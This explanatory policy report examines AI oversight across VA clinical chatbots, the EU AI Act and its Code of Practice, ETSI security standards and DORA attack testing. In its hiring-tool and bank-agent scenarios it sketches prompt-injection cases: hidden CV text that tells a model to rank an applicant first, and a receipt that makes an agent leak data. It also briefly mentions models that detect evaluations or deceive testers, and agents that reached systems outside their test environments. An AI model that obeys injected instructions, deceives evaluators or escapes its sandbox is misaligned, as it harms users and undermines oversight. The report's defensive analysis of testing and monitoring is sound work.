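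The analogy to a search engine works badly for notes and summaries, which account for 73 of the 79 clinical prompts. A search engine finds existing pages, and the doctor can see who wrote them, whereas a chatbot produces new text about a particular patient. VA OIG called the analogy flawed for this reason.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors for a user to catch. If a draft wrongly lists a blood thinner among a patient's medications, the doctor may well notice. If the draft leaves out that she stopped taking it last week, nothing on the page looks wrong. To catch the omission, the doctor has to remember the conversation or reread the transcript, and the chatbot was supposed to make rereading unnecessary.

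VA OIG cites a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues that measured hallucinations (false or invented statements) and omissions in AI-written clinical text. The hallucination rate was 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations were major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The text also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major. If both rates apply per sentence, 1,000 sentences of notes would contain about 15 hallucinations, 7 of them major, and about 35 of every 1,000 relevant source sentences would be missing, with 6 of those omissions major. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day, each 15 sentences long, would reach 1,000 sentences within four days.

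The study did not test the VA's tools or its staff's prompts, so the VA's error rates could be much lower or much higher. The inspectors suggested that the VA refine the prompts and test them for error rates, but they did not propose red-teaming.

The VA has a better argument than the search engine one. Its Maryland health system told WMAR-2 News, in *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns*, that clinicians use AI only as "a support tool" and that staff always make the decisions about care. If a doctor reads, corrects and signs every draft, the draft arguably isn't a principal basis for any decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings, who studied the federal inventory, told FedScoop that the principal-basis test was "extremely narrow", which could help the VA's case. However, the same argument would exempt Ambient AI Scribe, which also drafts notes for clinicians and which the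 VA classed as high-impact.

VA OIG referred to staff's "high-impact use" of the chatbots, but it recommended only that the VA evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should be adapted for them.

Labeling all of VA GPT high-impact would be excessive, since many people presumably use it for emails and meeting summaries. The VA could label only the clinical uses, which is how M-25-21 is meant to work, but it can't currently enforce this because it can't tell which conversations are clinical.

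### Why the VA put access first

VA leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The department's AI strategy, *Building the Future* (2025), has similar priorities. The first of its five priorities is to give employees more access to AI tools, and the fifth is to build veterans' trust through transparent and effective governance. According to U.S. Medicine, VA leaders also told Congress about a policy to "aggressively deploy" AI.

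This wasn't unreasonable in itself. VA GPT users say in surveys that they save two to three hours a week, which a doctor could spend with patients. The leaders could also cite M-25-21, which directs agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements. But the same memorandum directs agencies to manage risk in proportion to the anticipated harm, and the VA's own bulletin on generative AI had warned in 2023 that the technology could significantly harm veterans' privacy and safety.

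The teams involved were small. The National AI Institute, which leads on AI within the VA's health service, had three staff, probably too few to check prompts for a national hospital system. It worked with the chief AI officer's team through what the inspectors called an informal collaboration.

### Where a report of an error would go

Suppose a doctor at a VA hospital asks VA GPT to summarise a long record before she changes a patient's medication. The summary leaves out his kidney disease, and she notices. She will probably correct it and move on, leaving no record of the error.

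Clinicians who wanted to report a problem with VA GPT could post on its Teams feedback site, which received 1,303 posts and replies in 90 days. But the chief AI officer's team hosted that site, and the AI leaders had not coordinated with the VA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chatbots. Inspector General Cheryl Mason told WMAR-2 News that each clinician was "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report.

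The doctor could also use the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, in which the VA and the military's Defense Health Agency record medical errors and near misses. The system's list of causes had no entry for AI, so the hospital's patient safety manager might file the report by its outcome, as a medication error, without mentioning the chatbot.

Suppose a doctor in Texas copies the same prompt from the shared app and gets the same kind of omission. The system now holds reports of two medication errors from two hospitals, among roughly 180,000 submissions a year, and nothing links them. The VA can't search its medical records for other cases because nothing marks a note as AI-generated. Nobody vets the shared prompts, so a third hospital could start using this one the next day.

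The inspectors searched the safety reports for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. If 100 of the reports involved a chatbot error and each had a 1% chance of mentioning AI, the search would still find nothing 37% of the time. At a 5% chance, that would happen less than 1% of the time. The empty result is therefore reassuring only if staff tend to name the tool, which the form did not prompt them to do.

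The amount of AI in VA hospitals is another reason to doubt the zero. Nextgov's *VA accounts for majority of all agencies' safety- and rights-impacting AI* (2025) reports that, according to the VA, a large proportion of its AI uses are medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration. A year's worth of reports should probably include at least an incidental mention of AI, so it is more likely that staff don't write the term down.

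In 2025 the patient safety centre asked the Defense Health Agency to add AI to the list of causes, but the request led to no formal decision. The centre's AI lead reported one meeting about AI with the office that oversees the National AI Institute and told the inspectors, "We don't have the best answer yet."

The review established that the VA lacked safeguards and that the tools could cause harm. It did not identify a patient whom a chatbot error had harmed, but the VA had no way to show that the tools had not caused harm. The review also did not show that AI-drafted notes contain more mistakes than notes that tired doctors type themselves.

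### The recommendations and the response

VA OIG made three recommendations to the Under Secretary for Health, who runs the VA's health service:

1. Review how staff use the chatbots, define which clinical uses are permissible and who oversees them, and plan how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for high-impact tools such as Ambient AI Scribe should be adapted for clinical use of the chatbots.
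3. Build monitoring of AI risks into the existing patient safety programmes, and train staff to recognise and report problems.

The Under Secretary, John Bartrum, agreed with the first "in principle" and the other two outright, and set April 2027 as the target for all three. He promised guidance on performance tests before deployment, impact assessments, ongoing monitoring and training, which would cover four of the seven minimum practices. He did not say whether the VA would classify any clinical use of the chatbots as high-impact.

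The guidance will also include penalties for inappropriate use. Some penalty is probably necessary to enforce the rules, but penalties could discourage the reporting that the third recommendation depends on. A doctor who fears punishment for using VA GPT has good reason to leave it out of an incident report. The Joint Commission, which accredits VA hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events, which would reduce this problem.

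Soon after the January advisory, the VA gave the patient safety centre a place on its AI assessment subcommittee, and the centre began working with the Defense Health Agency on an AI category for the next update of the reporting system. The category should help, but only when a clinician realises that AI played a part. The centre has also supplied safety information for the support materials that accompany new AI tools.

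All three recommendations were still open in mid-June, according to VA OIG's tracking page. Bureaucracy Times reports that Bartrum has since resigned, effective 6 July, and that the VA's chief AI officer announced his departure in March. The plan assigns the work to committees, so it can continue without them, but neither of the senior officials most closely associated with the work will be at the VA in April 2027. The VA has also given staff another chatbot, which answers questions about its new records system. By August it had handled more than 53,000 questions from 8,000 users, according to MeriTalk.

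### Ninety complete entries

The VA's press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told Military Times that "deployed high-impact AI use cases are continuously monitored". This could be true even if the chatbots are unmonitored, because the statement covers only uses that the VA has labelled high-impact. The completed entries that FedScoop reported have the same limit. The VA filled in every required row, but none of those rows covered writing clinical notes with VA GPT.

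The completion rate was therefore 100%, but the coverage is unknown because the VA has no data on how many clinical uses should be on the list. An agency can raise its completion rate by removing the label from a use whose fields are blank.

When an agency removes a label, it can also discard work it has already done. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers in July 2026, gave no reason, and deleted the risk information it had published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said "the file gets thinner" just when a decision most needs explaining.

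The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described its approach to AI oversight to Military Times as "Show me, don't just tell me." In its 90 entries, the VA mostly makes claims without demonstrating them. During the review, it did not even claim to be testing or monitoring clinical use of the chatbots.

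## The EU AI Act and European security standards

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes a binding duty to red-team AI, which M-25-21 does not. The duty applies only to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sell AI for hiring, public benefits or policing are subject to different rules, under which they must test and monitor their systems but need not red-team them. People often confuse the two sets of rules and wrongly conclude that every high-risk system in Europe must be red-teamed.

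### Rules for models and rules for systems

A general-purpose model, such as the language model inside the hospital's chatbot, can do many different tasks. It has "systemic risk" under the Act if its capabilities are advanced enough to threaten health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

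Providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Adversarial testing is in practice another name for red-teaming. The testing is meant to find and reduce systemic risks, which narrows the duty considerably. A developer could meet it by thoroughly testing whether the model helps people build weapons, without testing its answers about blood thinners. The article also requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

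The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to finished systems and depend on what those systems are used for. They cover sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. Five articles contain most of the testing and monitoring duties.

| Article | Who must act | Operative words | In practice |
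|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" | Decide what counts as a pass, then test before sale |
| 12 | Provider | "automatic recording of events" | Build the system so that it keeps logs |
| 15 | Provider | "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Make the system reliable and hard to attack |
| 26 | Deployer | "monitor the operation of the high-risk AI system" | Watch the system in use, following the provider's instructions |
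| 72 | Provider | "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" | Gather data on performance after sale |

Article 9 is stricter than anything in M-25-21 because it requires providers to set their pass mark before testing. But providers still choose the mark themselves, and for most of the listed uses they also certify their own compliance.

For high-risk systems, Article 15 comes closest to requiring red-teaming. It requires them to resist outsiders who try to change their output, for instance by corrupting the training data or crafting inputs that cause mistakes. A provider would struggle to show this convincingly without attacking its own system, but the Act leaves the method open, so it could try to rely on design documents and ordinary security checks instead. EU financial law goes further and requires some banks to undergo scheduled attack tests on live systems.

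### What the Code of Practice asks of model developers

Article 55 leaves many details unspecified, including how much adversarial testing is enough. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) supply some of these details in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. They chaired the expert groups that drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the "small number of providers" with systemic-risk duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, among others, have signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

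A company that signs and follows the Code will probably have an easier time with the regulator, but it could still be in breach of the Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. However, the Code states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

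Each signatory writes a safety framework, a document that explains how it assesses and reduces risks. Before releasing a model, it then goes through four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model could create.
2. Analyse each risk, using model evaluations and outside information such as incident records.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards and start again.

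The developer sets the pass mark for the third step. Its framework must describe "systemic risk tiers", justify them, and roughly outline the safeguards that each tier would require. This improves on a promise of "rigorous testing" because the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises model providers, can check the developer's decision against the developer's own criteria. But two companies could set different limits for the same danger and both comply with the Code.

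#### How hard the testers must try

Evaluations have to draw out what a model can really do, a process called elicitation. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises this part of the Code. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods, match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, and reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers. For example, they might give the model more computing time or software tools, or train it further on the task.

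If a model can plan a particular cyberattack in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries once will most likely record a failure. Five attempts give a 41% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Criminals can try more than five times, so a single failed attempt would be poor evidence that the model is safe. The Institute found results based on five attempts in published tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

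The Code sets looser requirements for testing between these full assessments. Developers must run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose, such as a date or an amount of training. These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's detailed evaluation standards.

#### Outside evaluators

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what they should be able to examine, including the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. That version matters because a tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether the model has a dangerous ability. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for an evaluation.

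A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is comparable to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and couldn't. The second exemption is understandable, since few people have the skills to test for biological weapons risks, and fewer still are independent of the companies. But it also means the riskiest models might go without outside testing, because the experts they need are the hardest to find.

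Developers have some reason to resist giving outside evaluators generous access. Someone who can inspect a model's internals could leak valuable secrets, and a month of outside testing takes up staff time and can delay a release. To address these concerns, the Code requires evaluators to follow security and confidentiality rules, and it calls for "adequate" access without setting a minimum.

#### After release

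Monitoring continues once the public can use a model. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who report flaws, and searching public forums for signs of misuse. It doesn't specify how many conversations a developer should check or what share of misuse its monitoring should catch. Monitoring results can trigger another full assessment.

The rules for serious incidents are firmer. A developer must make its first report within 2 days if its model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also highlights the 2-day deadline. The deadlines begin when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so they may never begin for a developer with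 weak monitoring. Samwald and colleagues seem to have seen part of this problem. They note that evidence may be lost by the time anyone recognises an incident, and they want developers to keep relevant records beforehand.

| Subject | Figure in the Code | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Final at least two weeks before release; reviewed at least every 12 months | Which risks are acceptable |
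| Lighter tests | None | When to run them and what they cover |
| Outside evaluators | 20 business days, as an example | How many to use and how much access is adequate |
| Monitoring | None | Methods, frequency and alarm thresholds |
| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days | How to detect incidents in the first place |

Nearly all the figures in the Code are deadlines for paperwork. It sets no minimum number of attacks and no maximum success rate. Samwald and colleagues had a defensible reason for leaving these out, because the best test methods change quickly and a fixed number could be outdated within a year. The Code instead requires developers to keep up with the state of the art, which is harder for an inspector to check than a fixed number.

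### The ETSI standard and the British code behind it

Like the AI Act, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, includes testing requirements. ETSI, a standards organisation that began in telecommunications, adopted this security standard on 8 December 2025. The standard applies to "developers", who create or adapt AI, and "system operators", who run it in their own organisations. It covers any AI system intended for deployment, whether or not the system is high-risk under the AI Act.

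ETSI standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, a distinction that matters a lot for testing and monitoring.

| Subject | Mandatory ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | Developers security-test everything they release; operators test before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Existing models | Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Developers share their findings with operators |
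| Threats | Analyse threats and manage the risks | Review the analysis regularly |
| Updates | Supply security patches where possible; tell users before a model changes | Test again after a major update |
| Logs | Record system and user actions | Analyse the logs for breaches, anomalies and drift |
| Performance | No requirement | Monitor for changes that could affect security |

The mandatory monitoring provision requires an operator to keep logs but not to read them. The hospital from the earlier example could record every conversation with its chatbot, leave the records unread for a year, and still comply. The logs would help investigators after an attack, which is one of the purposes ETSI gives for them, but they wouldn't alert anyone during one. An organisation that followed only the "shall" provisions would not be doing continuous monitoring in any useful sense.

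The testing provisions are better because they require both the developer and the operator to test. Both must also design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, so a security test without attacks would be hard to justify. But ETSI doesn't specify a number of attempts or a pass mark, and the developer's own staff can do the testing.

EN 304 223 also deals only with security. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) mentions that the standard's companion guide includes a hospital chatbot that gives health advice and books appointments, nearly identical to the one described earlier. The standard would help that hospital protect against hidden instructions in an uploaded letter, but would help much less with wrong dosing advice.

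Almost all of this text comes from Britain. The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025 and intended from the start to submit it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. The code has the same 13 principles and nearly the same provisions on testing and logs. It is voluntary, so "shall" marks a requirement only for organisations that choose to follow it. In a 2024 government consultation, 80% of respondents supported the plan, though people who answer such consultations are unlikely to be typical of everyone who would have to do the work.

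#### Who checks

ETSI's EN 304 223 refers to a separate document, TS 104 216, for how an assessor should decide whether a system meets the standard. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the British technology trade association techUK described that document in January 2026 as still in development. Without an agreed method, two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. Customers can write the standard into a contract and ask for evidence, but the standard doesn't oblige suppliers to hire an outside assessor.

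ETSI (2026) has also published TS 104 008, a method for automated, repeated compliance checks, because it considers one-off audits inadequate for systems that keep changing. This could make monitoring more regular, but it would help only if someone had first chosen meaningful measurements. For example, a program could confirm every hour that logs exist without anyone reviewing their contents.

#### A European Standard without the force of law

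The "EN" in EN 304 223 marks it as a European Standard. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This obligation applies only to those bodies, and compliance with the standard is voluntary for companies.

The Commission requests a harmonised standard in support of a law and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers. EN 304 223 doesn't appear to have this status under the AI Act. Cadzow (2025), who chaired the committee that produced the standard, stated in *A view from ETSI TC SAI* that ETSI had "not been invited to address the AI Act Standardisation Request". The Estonian standards body, EVS, lists the associated directives or regulations as "None" in its catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for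 AI Models and Systems* (2025).

A hiring company that followed the ETSI standard perfectly would still have to show separately that it had met the EU AI Act. Two other standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the standards meant to support the Act. ETSI's publicity is easy to misread on this point. ETSI wrote in its May 2026 article that the upgrade to a European Standard brings "alignment with European legislation, including the EU AI Act", and Cadzow had reported that the earlier version matched most of the Act's requirements. Both claims could be true, and the standard may be a sensible starting point for Article 15.

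### Dates and enforcement

The Act takes effect in stages. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU legislators passed in 2026, delayed the high-risk rules shortly before many of them were due to start. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including adversarial testing |
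| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of the model duties; rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before August 2025 to comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

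The delay was 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The deadlines for the model duties did not change, although older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. So for now, Europe can enforce red-teaming of the newest large models but not testing of a hiring tool built on one of them.

The AI Office began using its powers within a month. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and divides the requests into two groups. The first group covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The second went to more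 than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

Mätzler reports that in the first group of requests, providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Their answers could reveal a lot about red-teaming. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself. It can also demand changes and fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

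The Commission became blunter after OpenAI's agents reached systems outside their test environments. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). If it finishes them and has enough skilled staff, it will no longer have to rely on developers' reports of their own tests.

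Mätzler describes smaller changes that could also matter. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on someone else's model. An employee who knows that a developer skipped its adversarial tests can now report it to the office. The office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The threats hadn't led to any announced penalty by 11 October, when Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission hadn't named the companies, and a request doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. Arab48 says the replies cover safety and security, but Mondaq puts the companies in the training-data group, so it is unclear how many developers have had to explain their red-teaming.

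### Should the high-risk duties have waited for standards?

The main argument for delay is that companies couldn't know what the law required. Its phrase "an appropriate level of accuracy" could mean almost anything for software that ranks job applicants. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such phrases into methods and measurements, but they weren't ready. A company that had built its own testing programme by August 2026 might have had to replace it when the standards arrived, which small companies would have found hardest to afford. Inspectors would also have lacked clear criteria, so two countries might have judged the same product differently.

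The Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, followed this reasoning. The duties would have started once standards and other support were ready, or on the two later dates at the latest. The fixed dates are better, because companies help to write the standards and shouldn't be able to postpone their own duties by writing slowly. But if the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, those companies can use the same argument to ask for another delay.

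Critics can point out that the Act does not make the duties depend on standards. The rules for models started with only the Code of Practice, which experts drafted in under a year. Delay also means that the people the Act is meant to protect will spend another 16 months applying for jobs and benefits through systems that the Act does not require anyone to test. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but a rejected applicant would usually have to suspect a problem before using them.

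The delay may also leave some high-risk systems untested for years after 2027. The Act generally exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Every high-risk system sold during the extra 16 months can therefore qualify for the exemption.

The case for waiting is much stronger for some duties than for others. It's hard to set a fair error rate for hiring software, and a standard would help. But a company doesn't need a standard to keep logs, write down its pass mark before a test, or record customer complaints. Legislators could have started those duties on time and postponed only the ones that depend on agreed measurements.

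### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

Suppose a software company in Utrecht sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to hire shop staff. The tool runs on a large model from an American developer. The developer is the provider of the model, the Utrecht company is the provider of the high-risk system, and the supermarket chain is the deployer. Once the high-risk duties apply, the three divide the work roughly as follows.

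| | Model developer | Software company | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Adversarial tests for systemic risks | Tests of the ranking tool against a pass mark it chose beforehand | None required |
| Monitoring | Misuse and serious incidents involving the model | Performance of the tool across its customers | The tool's operation in its own hiring |
| Records | Test results and a model report for the AI Office | Technical documents and a monitoring plan | Logs, for at least six months |
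| Regulator | AI Office | National authority | National authority |

The last row has an exception. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises both the model and the tool if the same company or group makes them.

The Utrecht company can't easily avoid the Act's requirements by relabeling its system, the way American agencies have with their résumé software. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Ranking applicants by their work history and skills is profiling, even if an official reads the top 20 files.

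The first gap concerns instructions hidden in CVs. An applicant might add white text that instructs the model to rank her first. The model's developer looks for systemic risks, which don't include one undeserved interview at a supermarket. The supermarket doesn't see the hidden text, only an ordinary CV with a high score. That leaves the Utrecht company. Article 15 requires it to make its tool resistant to such manipulation, but the company doesn't have to hire anyone to attempt it.

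If the company did run 200 such attacks and none worked, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, if 200 real applicants tried the same tricks each year, about three might succeed.

Updates are another problem. The Utrecht company tested its tool in January. In March the developer replaces the model behind the tool, and the new version gives less credit for part-time work. The developer tested the new model for weapons and cyberattack risks. The company should eventually find the change through its required monitoring, but the Act doesn't set a deadline for retesting. EN 304 223 recommends new security tests after a major update, but those wouldn't cover the treatment of part-time work. The best protection would be a contract requiring the developer to announce changes in advance and keep the old version available while customers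 test the new one.

The last gap is in the monitoring data. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of men and 17% of women with similar qualifications. If 100 men and 100 women apply to the supermarket, the tool would shortlist about 20 men and 17 women. A difference of at least that size would appear by chance more than half the time even if the tool treated everyone alike, so the supermarket would have no reason to investigate. Across fifty customers with the same number of applicants, the tool would shortlist about 1,000 of 5,000 men and 850 of 5,000 women. A difference that large would appear by chance less than once in a thousand times.

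Only the Utrecht company could see the pattern, and only if the supermarkets sent it their results. Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant", but each supermarket's own figures look harmless, so none would think it had anything relevant to report. Article 72 makes the provider responsible for collecting the data, which it can do by writing a reporting requirement into its sales contracts. A regulator checking whether a company takes its monitoring duty seriously could start by asking for those contracts.

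Until December 2027, the public evidence about such a tool will usually be at the first level, a statement on the seller's website. The evidence about the large models is probably at a higher level, because the Code requires their developers to document tests against criteria they set in advance. That evidence would reach the third level if the AI Office has received the results. Outsiders can't confirm this yet, because the Commission has published neither the replies to its requests nor any evaluation of its own.

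## European banks and scheduled attack tests on live systems

EU financial law contains a much more detailed red-teaming duty than the AI Act, but the duty covers computer systems in general, and the testing rules don't mention AI. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, requires the most important banks and other financial institutions to arrange attacks on their own live systems at least every three years. The legal term for this is threat-led penetration testing, because the testers imitate criminals or hostile states that might target the institution.

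Articles 26 and 27 of DORA, available on EUR-Lex, set out the testing duty. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) adds technical standards that mirror TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), a framework from the EU's central banks. A bank may follow TIBER-EU or a national version, provided it also meets DORA's requirements. Greece's central bank and securities regulator announced their version only in late October 2026, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos's *Επιτροπή Κεφαλαιαγοράς* (2026).

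### One test from start to finish

Banks on the official list of systemically important banks must run attack tests on their live systems unless the authority in charge decides that their risks don't justify it. The same rule applies to clearing houses, the biggest trading venues and insurers, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, confirms that only selected institutions have to run these tests. Most others must still check the systems behind their critical functions every year, but they can use ordinary methods such as vulnerability scans.

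The bank appoints a control team, a few employees who know about the test and manage it. The security staff who will face the attack, known as the blue team, must not know about it, because people who expect an attack are more alert than usual, which would make the bank's defences look better than they are.

Within six months of the authority's notice, the bank submits a document that lists all its critical or important functions, such as payments, and explains why it has left any of them out of the test. The document also proposes "flags", the targets that the testers will try to reach, such as the ability to alter a payment. The bank's board and the authority must both approve the document, so the bank can't leave out its weakest function without the authority knowing.

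An outside threat intelligence firm then spends about four weeks finding out what an attacker could learn about the bank. It looks for staff passwords on sale, web addresses that customers could mistake for the bank's, and details employees have posted online that could help an attacker. It proposes attack scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. Together these must threaten service availability, data integrity and the confidentiality of information. One scenario may involve a threat that nobody has seen yet.

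The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and targets the live systems that customers are using. The testers might send a phishing email to someone in accounts, use her login to enter the internal network, and then try to reach the payment system. They report every week to the control team and the authority. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login. Otherwise they could spend the whole test trying to get past a strong outer defence and never find the weaknesses in the inner ones.

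After the attack, the control team tells the blue team that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to report which flags they reached and how. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the blue team reports which steps it noticed and replays the attack with the testers. The two sides also hold a joint exercise on the weaknesses they found and, where relevant, on anything the testers couldn't try.

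Once the authority accepts both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For every finding, the plan lists the root cause, the proposed fix, its expected completion date and the staff responsible. A bank that spent the full six months on scoping and ran the attack for the minimum 12 weeks could need about 60 weeks, plus the authority's approval time.

Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the test met the rules. Authorities in other EU countries can recognise the attestation, so the bank should not have to repeat the test in each country where it operates.

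### Who may attack a bank

| | External testers | Internal testers | Threat intelligence firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | A manager with 5 years' experience and at least two testers with 2 years each | A lead and at least two others, all employed by the bank or its group's IT company for the past 12 months | A manager with 5 years' experience and at least one colleague with 2 years |
| Track record | Five references, and five earlier assignments between them | The authority considers the standards for external testers | Three references, and three earlier assignments between them |
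| Main limit | Must be separate from the threat intelligence staff | Need the authority's approval | Always from outside the bank |

An institution that tests with its own staff must bring in external testers every three tests. On a three-year cycle, that could mean one external test in nine years. Banks that the EU classes as "significant" must use external testers every time. A mixed team counts as internal, so an institution can't meet the rule by adding one outsider.

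None of these qualifications concerns AI. A team could meet every requirement in the table without ever having attacked a language model.

### What the attestation certifies

DORA and its standards cover nearly everything that a checker needed to know about the hospital's invented clause. The exception is the pass mark.

The attestation must give the dates of the test, the functions it covered, the length of the attack, whether internal testers took part and which documents the authority examined. It doesn't have to include how many flags the testers reached, so a bank whose testers reached every flag can receive the same attestation as one whose defenders stopped them in the first week.

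There is a reasonable case for not requiring banks to repel the attack. The European Commission describes the test as a "learning experience", and a bank that could fail would have good reason to hire lenient testers and propose easy flags. The authority also sees the findings and the remediation plan, so it doesn't rely on the attestation alone. But a business customer who saw only the attestation would learn that the bank had run a proper test, without learning how secure the bank is.

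### A bank's customer-service agent

Now suppose the Lisbon bank's mobile app gains an AI agent, a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. The agent explains charges, blocks lost cards, updates contact details and refunds disputed fees of up to €50. The attack test would include the agent only if it supported one of the functions in scope. It probably does, because it can change the phone number to which the bank sends payment codes, but an agent that only answered questions might not.

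| Failure | Example | Would the attack test find it? | A better way to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen data | A hidden instruction in an uploaded receipt makes the agent reveal another customer's balance | Probably, if the agent is in scope | |
| Misused permissions | A tester persuades the agent to change a victim's phone number, then intercepts a payment code | Probably, if the agent is in scope | |
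| Wrong advice | The agent says a mortgage has no early repayment charge when it has one | Only by accident | Compare sampled answers with the bank's terms |
| Unequal treatment | Customers who write poor Portuguese get fewer refunds | Very unlikely | Compare outcomes for similar complaints |
| Drift | The agent quotes last year's overdraft rate | Only by accident | Repeat the same checks regularly and after every change |

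The test suits the first two failures because an attacker could benefit from either. A live test also examines the agent's real connections to other systems, which a laboratory copy might lack. Some models can detect an evaluation, and a live test may make this harder because it takes place among real customers' requests.

Wrong advice involves no attacker and gives testers no flag to capture. If the agent handles 10,000 questions about charges a month and gets one in 200 wrong, it misleads 50 customers a month, even if the bank repels every attack. Unequal treatment is even harder to detect from a few conversations. If the agent granted refunds to 30% of fluent writers and 24% of others, the bank would need about 850 similar complaints from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more than three testers trying to avoid attention would send.

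Drift is a problem mostly because tests are infrequent. A 12-week attack every three years covers about 8% of the period, and the bank could replace the model behind its agent several times before the next test. Ordinary bank software already has this weakness. Debrecen Sun's *Upgrading Banks’ Capacity to Manage Digital Risks* (2026) summarises an article in which Anneli Tuominen, a member of the Supervisory Board of the European Central Bank (ECB), reports that 38% of major IT incidents in 2025 originated from changes to IT systems.

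Much of the procedure would work for AI unchanged, particularly the scoping document and the remediation plan. The testers' report must currently list which flags the testers reached and which they didn't, but it doesn't have to say how many times they tried. For AI, the report should also give the number of attempts beside each result, because a few failed attempts against a language model prove little, as the earlier cyberattack example showed.

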